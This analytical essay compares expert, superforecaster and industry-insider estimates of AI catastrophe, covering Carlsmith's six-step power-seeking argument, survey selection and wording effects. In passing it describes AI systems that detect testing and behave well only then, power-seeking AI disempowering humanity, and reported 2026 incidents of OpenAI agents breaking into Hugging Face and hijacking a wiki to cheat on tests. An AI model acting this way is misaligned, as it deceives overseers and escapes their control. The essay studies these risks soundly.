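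These calculations are rough. They divide medians, and the experts' medians come from just over 20 people. The wording also changed, from extinction caused by AI in the XPT to human extinction with no cause named in the later questions. Superforecasters in the XPT had put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, the same as their later answer for a world with AGI. Some of their increase from 0.225% to 1% may therefore reflect nuclear war or other dangers, in which case faster AI progress would explain even less of the disagreement.

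LEAP's 2026 results support the same conclusion. If AGI arrives this century, superforecasters now expect it slightly earlier than experts do, with a median date of 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. Since mid-2025, superforecasters have also raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts have. Yet their median estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 is still about half the experts'.

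If superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks because they expect the future to resemble the past, the same habit might also make them underestimate what AGI would do, and correcting their predicted dates wouldn't fix that. Some evidence suggests that forecasters underestimate dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with dangerous biological work.

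The AI Digest respondents made a similar mistake. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. But three-quarters of those respondents were already worried about AI, so sceptics aren't the only people who make this kind of error. OpenAI also sets its own ratings, and a "high" rating means only that a model could help someone cause harm. Forecasts of actual deaths would be a better test, but LEAP's question about smaller AI disasters runs until 2050.

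## Does knowing how AI works help in judging catastrophe?

Machine learning researchers know a lot about whether people could build dangerous AI, but they have no special knowledge of how governments or armies would respond to it. When superforecasters and other reviewers estimated the likelihood of each step toward catastrophe, they disagreed mostly about what would happen once such AI was in use.

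### When experts have good judgment

In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied skilled experts such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had studied people's mistakes, so they expected to disagree. They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for the available signs to predict what happens next, and the person needs plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

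Nurses who care for very sick newborns meet both conditions, and some could spot a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers don't meet them, because a share's price already reflects any public information about its prospects.

People can be experts at one task in their field and not at another. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but bad at noticing fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think most professional expertise is uneven in this way, and warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to which tasks they do well.

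Their paper is about intuition, whereas some estimates of AI risk come from months of careful reasoning. But Larrick and Feiler argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that expertise in general depends on a predictable task and on immediate, accurate feedback. People also usually choose their final number by feel, even after a long argument about AI.

AI researchers can learn some things well by trial and error. Someone who changes how a model is trained can often find out within days or weeks whether its scores improved, and then try again. No one has had such practice at predicting whether AI will overpower humanity.

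Nuclear specialists did better than other people at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, so Kahneman and Klein's view that long-range political forecasting is close to impossible seems too strong. But those specialists could study earlier weapons programmes, and AI experts have no earlier AI takeovers to study.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease with unwashed hands. Safety tests on AI could mislead researchers in a different way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) considers systems that can detect whether they are in training or in use. A misaligned system of this kind could behave well in every test,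 and its developers would grow more confident with each pass without good reason.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used six steps to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. By "existential catastrophe" he meant an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, whether or not it kills everyone.

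The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith worries that a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

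| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Most useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | Machine learning, computer chips |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Machine learning, economics |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Machine learning, AI safety |
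| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Companies, regulation, politics |
| 5. AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Military affairs, biology, cybersecurity, government |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Ethics |

The result is about 5%, though by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Adding only ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities would produce a similar increase, from 5% to 12%.

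Knowledge of machine learning helps most with the first three steps. On step 3, for example, Carlsmith thought developers might remove most dangerous tendencies by training strongly against any power-seeking they could observe. He also thought a system might pretend to be safer than it was. Researchers can study both possibilities in today's models, but they have to guess whether the results will hold for much more capable ones.

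Step 4 depends more on how people behave. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first, and he thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. As precedents, he noted that nuclear accidents had led some countries to use less nuclear power, and that people had largely refrained from cloning humans. But he expected less responsible developers to take risks and put pressure on the others to keep up, and he was pessimistic about international cooperation because of its record on climate change. One of his reviewers objected that far more people can emit greenhouse gases than can build this kind of AI. Someone who has studied arms control or industrial accidents may be better able to settle that argument than someone who trains models.

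Step 5, the disempowerment of humanity, requires a much bigger disaster than the trillion dollars of damage in step 4, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. To cause it, an AI might need money, computing power, weapons or human helpers. Carlsmith points out that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and that some scientific work requires laboratories and physical experiments. But an AI might have no "return address" for a country to threaten with retaliation, so nuclear deterrence might not work against it. Biologists and military planners know more about most of these matters than AI researchers do.

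Technical knowledge still matters at step 5, because the speed of AI progress affects how long people have to respond. Nate Soares, who also reviewed the report, thought that only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to cause a major disaster but still weak enough that people could stop them. If progress is fast, AI could pass through that range before anyone learns much from the warning.

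### How superforecasters judged the same steps

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each step. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and could update their forecasts in a final round in May 2023. Good Judgment classed some of them as AI experts. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their final medians.

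Twelve other reviewers, including Soares and Neel Nanda, had already given their own numbers. Not all of them answered every question, so their medians below come from 10 to 12 answers:

| Step | Carlsmith | Other reviewers (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 57.5% | 58% |
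| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 2.75% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technical steps. Their medians for the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, and their estimate of how hard it is to make AI safe almost exactly matched that of the other reviewers. They were far less worried than Carlsmith about what would happen next. His estimates for the last three steps multiply to 25%, while theirs multiply to 0.5%.

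The superforecasters and Carlsmith differ most on whether AI that had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. The superforecasters' median is 5%, and Carlsmith's estimate is 40%. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for all six steps gives about 0.2%. Replacing only their 5% with Carlsmith's 40% would raise that to 1.7%.

So an analyst can't defend Carlsmith's higher estimate just by saying that AI researchers understand the technology better. The superforecasters already accepted most of the technical case. They may have an advantage at step 4, because their tournaments gave them practice at predicting how governments behave, though nobody has comparable practice at step 5.

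The superforecasters may have had weaker systems in mind, though. They gave an 80% chance that the systems in step 1 would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. The definitions differ, so both answers can be right, but Carlsmith questioned whether the difference in wording justified so large a gap. Anyone who imagined fairly modest systems at step 1 would doubt that they could overpower humanity at step 5. In that case, some of the apparent disagreement about armies and governments is really about how capable the AI would be.

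Step 6 is different because it is mostly an ethical question. Some people might think a future run by AI could be a good one, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't show who is right about that. Without this step, Carlsmith's estimates imply a 5.4% chance of disempowerment and the superforecasters' imply 0.5%, still about a tenfold gap. Neither figure is an estimate of AI catastrophe as the XPT defined it.

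Multiplying medians gives only a rough picture. The product of the superforecasters' medians is a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%, while the product of the other reviewers' medians is about 9%, three times their overall estimate. Some reviewers also thought that splitting the argument into so many steps biases the answer downwards. People may hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, or forget how much the earlier steps would change their view of the later ones. Carlsmith accepted that this could happen, and added that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his steps were false.

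Reading the same detailed argument didn't lead the reviewers to agree either. Soares put the overall risk above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, nearly four million times lower. Thorstad gave step 3 only a 0.1% chance and step 5 only 0.5%.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly after seeing the superforecasters' answers. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions. But he conceded that good forecasters might be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they do it. He also reasoned that he would have become more worried if they had given higher numbers, so to be consistent he should become somewhat less worried when they didn't.

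### Are people who know the safety arguments more worried?

The best-known evidence comes from Field (2025), who surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. He asked respondents how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

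One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which underlies Carlsmith's worry. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Only 21% knew it at least fairly well, though the abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers about whether the risks were overstated.

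The difference was larger between people who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and those who didn't. Of those who knew about it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Knowing how to build AI wasn't associated with more concern, and the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than the others were. "Knowing how AI works" can therefore mean two kinds of knowledge that are associated with different opinions, so the results of a survey of "AI experts" will depend on which kind it selects for.

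Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and cites him as showing that exposure to safety arguments partly explains why experts disagree about p(doom). His survey can't show that, because he asked people whether they agreed with statements, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and the results don't show whether they learned the arguments before or after they became worried.

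People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, while people who find the basic argument silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Astrologers and epidemiologists both know more about their subjects than outsiders do and take them more seriously, but only the epidemiologists are right to. A correlation between knowledge and concern doesn't show which of these groups AI safety researchers resemble.

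The safety researchers in Field's sample could also account for much of the correlation. They were only about 9% of respondents, but they knew the safety terms best and were much less likely than anyone else to call the risks overstated. Most of them came through the fellowship that funded his study.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to showing cause and effect. He randomly gave each person one of four short texts, then asked about the same statements again. Three were warnings, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes worry, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued after it.

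People who studied the arguments for much longer provide a better test, especially if researchers recruited them to do so. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration were recruited this way, and their estimates hardly moved. FRI had picked them partly for their low estimates, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. But the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report also ended with a low estimate, 1%. So lack of exposure to the arguments is a poor explanation for superforecasters' low estimates, though it may still explain why some machine learning researchers aren't worried.

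Carlsmith noticed the opposite problem in his own circle, writing that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned" and that this had probably affected his judgment. An analyst can reasonably treat knowledge of the safety literature as a sign that someone understands the case for worry, but not as evidence that the case is correct.

### Do skilled forecasters always give low estimates?

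Eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave a combined 25% chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe happened before the relevant kind of AI existed. The group says it mostly invited people with very strong records on public forecasting sites, and that a few were also superforecasters.

The group's members knew more about AI than most forecasters do. About five had some expertise in it, and most had at least read Carlsmith's report, which the group discussed section by section over several weekly meetings. The member who collected the forecasts had expected "tons of skepticism" about the report, but almost everyone seemed to put the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more.

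Takeover is a different event from extinction or mass death, so the 25% isn't comparable with the XPT's 0.38% or 2.13%. A closer comparison assumes that people develop AGI by 2070. In that case, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 6%. The superforecasters' question covered only AGI that escapes human control, and only until 2200, but these differences seem too small to explain a sixfold gap.

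So forecasting skill doesn't necessarily lead to a low estimate, but it isn't clear why Samotsvety's was so high. Six of the eleven forecasters were already highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, and some members had come in through social connections. The other five still gave a takeover a 14% chance, which suggests that the members' background explains some of the group's 25% estimate, but not all of it.

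However, the 14% rests on very few people. Samotsvety combined its forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. With five forecasters, that leaves only three. The eleven members' individual estimates of a takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, about a thirtyfold difference, even though they had discussed the same report together and mostly had strong records.

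## Who is counted as an expert, and who answers?

The result of an expert survey depends on who went into the field, whom the researchers invited and who replied. Selection at any of these stages can raise or lower the estimate, even if everyone answers honestly.

### Who goes into the field

People who fear AI have more reason than others to make its safety their career, so AI safety researchers may be more worried than other people who know just as much. Among people who build AI, selection could work in the opposite direction, because someone who thinks the work might kill everyone may refuse to do it or resign. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, according to SMARTmania. But fear can also keep people in a company. Neel Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. A company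 can lose worried engineers and attract worried safety researchers at the same time, so it's unclear whether selection makes its staff more or less worried on average.

The closest data come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked published researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9% to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about the subject because they are already worried.

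The same paper reports a more dramatic difference, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. These figures are hard to trust because another table in the paper puts the median for that outcome at 5% in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of the first group's answers are above 10%.

If the 9% and 5% are right, estimates differ less than twofold with interest in the subject, compared with the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction in the XPT. But making AI safety a career probably selects for worry more strongly than having thought a lot about the subject. Researchers in industry and academia had the same median, 5%, which is weak evidence against the idea that people who work for companies are less worried. However, "industry" covered any company, not just the developers of frontier AI.

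### Whom the researchers invite

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted to know what "the best experts" thought. Anyone who asks this has to decide who the best experts are.

To avoid judging individuals, AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published in any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). As AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues, this is more transparent than picking experts by hand, but it misses people who don't publish. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in these venues. This makes the results a poor guide to what industry insiders think.

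FRI chose LEAP's members for their prominence. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Only 20 of these 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so we can also learn little about insiders from LEAP's medians.

The mix of professions hardly affected LEAP's early forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared the four groups in pairs on each question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. These results don't show whether economists and computer scientists agree about catastrophe, because people who agree about progress can still disagree about catastrophe. Superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time on the same early questions, yet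 the experts' median estimate for AI catastrophe by 2100 is about twice the superforecasters'. FRI's summary of Wave 9 gives one median for all the experts, so it doesn't show whether the professions agree either.

The 272 experts on the MIT panel were people who work on AI's harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They recruited through their own database, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public form where anyone could nominate themselves. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds.

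Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Both effects would push the estimates up.

| Survey | How people got in | Number of experts | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Open call, then selection by staff | About 30 AI experts | AI catastrophe by 2050 | Median 5% |
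| AI Impacts, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Published in one of six venues in 2022 | 2,778 (15% of those contacted) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Published in one of six venues in 2023 | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 counted | As above | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| LEAP Wave 9, May–June 2026 | Chosen by FRI for prominence in four fields | 339 on the panel at launch | AI catastrophe by 2050 | Median 2% |
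| MIT Delphi study, September–November 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Database, nominations, networks and volunteers | 272; 20% of the 826 invitees whose replies the team could track | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030 | Mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The MIT study's figures are means, while people usually quote medians from the other surveys. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median, so the MIT panel's medians might be much lower than its means. The panel's highest mean estimate was 21.5%, for harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval accounts for chance variation among the kind of people who took part, but not for the possibility that such people are more worried than other experts.

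Two other examples show how much recruitment can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% range before the event, compared with 5% among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. The questions differed slightly, but most of the gap presumably comes from who attends such an event. Nanda and Ladish spoke in a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with current and former AI company employees. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and acknowledges that most of those who agreed had something to say and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

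### Why LEAP's experts gave lower estimates than the XPT's

The experts' median for AI catastrophe by 2050 was 5% in the XPT and 2% in LEAP. The difference could come from the wording, changes in experts' views, who took part, or chance.

The superforecasters' median for 2050 was 0.73% in the XPT and 0.88% in LEAP. LEAP's question was about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", so a respondent might leave out a nuclear war that AI helped to start. If that wording had more than halved the experts' answers, it should have lowered the superforecasters' answers too, unless they had become much more worried between the two surveys.

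Changed views don't seem to explain it either, because news about AI should have pushed estimates up. Portfolio reports that between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, AI Impacts' respondents moved their forecast of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, from 2059 to 2042. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI Impacts' surveys also show no sign of a general fall in concern for other reasons, such as better safety research.

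That leaves the choice of experts as the most likely explanation, since many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism. LEAP's experts give estimates about as high as those of the XPT's AI experts only in the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The XPT's AI experts gave their estimates without assuming such rapid progress, and the experts in that tournament didn't expect advanced AI until 2046. The XPT's AI experts therefore seem to have been more worried than LEAP's about any given level of AI. They may be right, but it is misleading to call either group's figure "the AI experts' estimate".

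Some of the difference could also be luck. For a random sample of 30 people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the tenth-lowest answer to the tenth-highest. Hanania describes the XPT experts' answers about extinction by 2100 as spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If so, about a third were below 1% and a third above 10%, so the interval runs from roughly 1% to 10%. If the answers about catastrophe by 2050 varied as much, 30 other experts recruited the same way could easily have given a median of 2%.

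### What happens if worried people reply more often

Suppose a field has 1,000 people, of whom 200 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 1%. The worried people are more interested in the survey, so 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others.

| | People | Estimate | Reply rate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 200 | 20% | 30% | 60 |
| Others | 800 | 1% | 10% | 80 |

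The true mean and the mean of the replies are:

True mean = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%

Survey mean = (60 × 20% + 80 × 1%) ÷ 140 ≈ 9.1%

The survey nearly doubles the mean, but the median stays at 1% because 80 of the 140 replies come from the less worried group. The median is therefore less sensitive to who replies, but if worried people were more than four times as likely to reply as the others, they would make up most of the respondents and the median would jump to 20%.

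In a real survey, the median can also jump because people tend to give round numbers. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median was 10%, and 51% of respondents gave at least that. If researchers with that view were just 5% more likely to reply than others, fewer than half of all researchers would hold it, and the true median would be below 10%. The 5% median from 2023 is less sensitive to who replies. That year, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. They would have had to be 37% more likely to reply than others for the true share to be only half.

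Respondents' use of round numbers also helps explain why the median doubled between the two surveys while the mean rose by only about two points. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. A modest shift in opinion, or in who replied, would have been enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

### Checks on who replied

The number of replies can't show whether a sample is representative. In 2023 about 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't answer. The share of everyone contacted who would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if none of the people who didn't answer would, to 94%, if all of them would. So AI Impacts has to rely on other evidence that the people who replied resemble the ones who didn't.

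AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting worried people in particular. Its survey invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It offered everyone $50 or an equivalent reward for a survey that took about 16 minutes. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so the questions about extinction can't have driven many away. AI Impacts also calculated the median for a worst case in which the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were the least worried of all, and it was still 5%.

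Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Compared with the average invitee, researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median estimate of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America, so the lower reply rate in Asia probably makes the overall estimate slightly too low.

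The most convincing check is to look only at respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5%, the same as the whole sample's, and AI Impacts argues that concern about AI risk is unlikely to have been their reason for taking part. Other answers suggest that the sample wasn't full of campaigners. Of the respondents asked why people worry about AI, 55% blamed misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. Slightly more respondents wanted AI progress to speed up (38%) than to slow down (35%).

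The results could still be biased if people who think the whole subject is silly chose not to answer. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, although most of them probably left before reaching the page that first mentioned extinction. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a way to explain why, but only 12 did, which is too few to measure the bias. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they objected to the consequences of such research.

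AI Impacts has still done more to check for this problem than most researchers who run such surveys. It compares its 15% reply rate with the 4% that O'Donovan and colleagues got in a larger survey of AI researchers in 2025. Its checks make it unlikely that enthusiasts for AI safety produced the 5% median. They are less reassuring about the mean, which a few very worried people can raise, or about the 10% median from 2024, when the reply rate was lower.

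### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question, so differences between the answers are unlikely to come from who replied. The median was 5% when the question asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or similar disempowerment, and it was still 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years". The median was 10% for the third version, which asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome.

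These answers are inconsistent as a group. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. The means show the same problem, at 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI advances in general, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large in samples of this size. A specific story about how AI could kill people may be easier to imagine. An analyst should be wary of small differences between surveys, since rewording alone can double the median.

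The same respondents' forecasts of AI progress depended even more on how the question was asked. In 2023 they gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, their date was 2116. The questions differed in other ways too, but an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

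Survey results can be misreported even when the question was clear. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first wrote that LEAP's average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched the state of AI. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. FRI corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

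The largest wording effect came when FRI showed members of the public the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in odds. The public's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might show a similar, perhaps smaller, effect.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who write 5% mean a tiny probability. Someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are even harder to read as "almost never". And those who had thought longest about AI gave slightly higher estimates. If comparisons with lightning led people to lower their estimates, this group should have given lower ones, since they have had more time to come across such comparisons.

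The first two reasons are good, but the third doesn't account for selection. People who compare AI with lightning and decide that the risk is negligible have little reason to keep thinking about it, so they are unlikely to join the group that has thought about it a lot. Repeating FRI's experiment on AI researchers and superforecasters would be the better way to find out.

### Do superforecasters pass the same test?

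Selection also affects superforecasters, starting with who takes up forecasting. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within a decade may not want to spend several years predicting oil prices and border clashes. If so, too few superforecasters hold that view, and the group's estimates of AI risk could be too low. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the views of people who enter forecasting tournaments with those of people who don't.

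Forecasting tournaments may have selected for people who expect little change in any field, because that expectation is usually right on short-range questions. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do, so any strong bias they once had against rapid change in AI no longer shows in their AGI forecasts, though it may still affect their estimates of catastrophe.

Refusals could bias the result in the other direction. Three superforecasters, for example, stayed out of the XPT because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. AI Impacts compared the people who answered its survey with those who didn't. A similar check on superforecasters would be easier, because the pool is small and its members' past forecasts are on record.

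Superforecasters form a small social group, and many have worked in the same elite teams. FRI drew on this group for both the XPT and LEAP, so the close match between the superforecasters' medians in the two studies is weaker confirmation than it looks.

A standard formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always make the same mistake. Averaging n of them is then only as good as averaging this number of independent forecasters:

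n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 60 superforecasters on LEAP's panel at its launch are worth about 3.2 independent forecasters. The 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey would be worth only about 3.3, because the formula never gives more than 1 ÷ ρ, however large the survey.

Nobody knows the value of ρ for forecasts of AI catastrophe, and it may differ between groups. AI safety researchers who read the same arguments and attend the same meetups could easily have a higher ρ than published researchers spread around the world. But unless ρ is close to zero, adding people who learned about AI in a different way improves an estimate more than adding hundreds more from the same group.

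## What do insiders know, and what do they gain by saying it?

Industry insiders see new models, internal test results and accidents before most other people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes months of conversations with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded increasingly "spooked". It argues that it would be reckless not to take them seriously, because they have seen models that the public hasn't. But insiders also have salaries, shares and employers to think about, so an analyst has to ask why they are speaking as well as what they know.

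### What insiders see first

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI told the public within days, but detailed accounts of how the agents had behaved didn't come out until late August. Although OpenAI's staff weren't the first to know about the attack, for about five weeks they could study far more evidence than the public.

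The delay can be longer. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* recounts that OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in 2026 and used it to cheat in tests, but the public learned of this only when Reuters revealed it in September. Official testers can also lack access to new models. According to RMF24's *Sztuczna inteligencja unicestwi ludzkość?*, Anthropic didn't give its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to any AI safety institute outside the United States, including Britain's.

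Seeing a model early gives insiders good evidence of what AI can do, and sometimes of how it misbehaves, but much weaker evidence of whether AI will kill everyone. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hubinger worries less about today's chatbots than about AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass people. He says this process is happening faster than Anthropic expected. Inside information can help him judge its speed, but not how governments and armies would respond.

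Coxon's inside knowledge has similar limits. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners later. He also said it is "just a daily fact" of the work that models recognise when someone is testing them. That is useful because it gives us a reason to distrust reassuring test results.

Insiders often can't publish their evidence, and Axios concedes that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". An analyst can learn more from an insider who describes a specific failed test than from one who gives a percentage, because someone may later be able to check the test.

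### Reasons to exaggerate

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting rules that protect established companies from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article that takes his side, reports that he later compared the oversight Amodei wanted to a "DMV for AI", after the American licensing offices known for their queues. Sacks still called losing control of AI a legitimate worry, but said companies had inflated it beyond the evidence.

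Other critics suspect different motives. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people have often dismissed such warnings as attempts to advertise powerful products, or to present the speakers as the best people to manage them. Shendruk argues that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is causing now. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggests that companies asking for a slowdown may want protection from lawsuits. A lot of money was also at stake in September 2026, when Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to Axios.

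High estimates may also help with recruitment. A company that talks openly about the danger can presumably find it easier to hire people like Nanda, who want their work to reduce it.

Some of these charges conflict. Sacks thinks the companies want a powerful new regulator, while Huang says they are "actually not asking for more laws". A company could want both a licensing system and immunity from lawsuits, but an analyst would need evidence from its lobbying to show that it does.

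Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that many experts with no company to promote are just as worried, citing AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. He also points out that Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser who proposed that AI companies form a coalition and coordinate with an international body. So he was interested in coordination years before he had a company that might profit from it.

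The evidence from 2013 and 2017 makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product. It doesn't show that his current proposals are free of self-interest, since a sincerely worried person can still prefer rules that suit his company. The survey is less useful for defending Hubinger's figure, because its question had no deadline.

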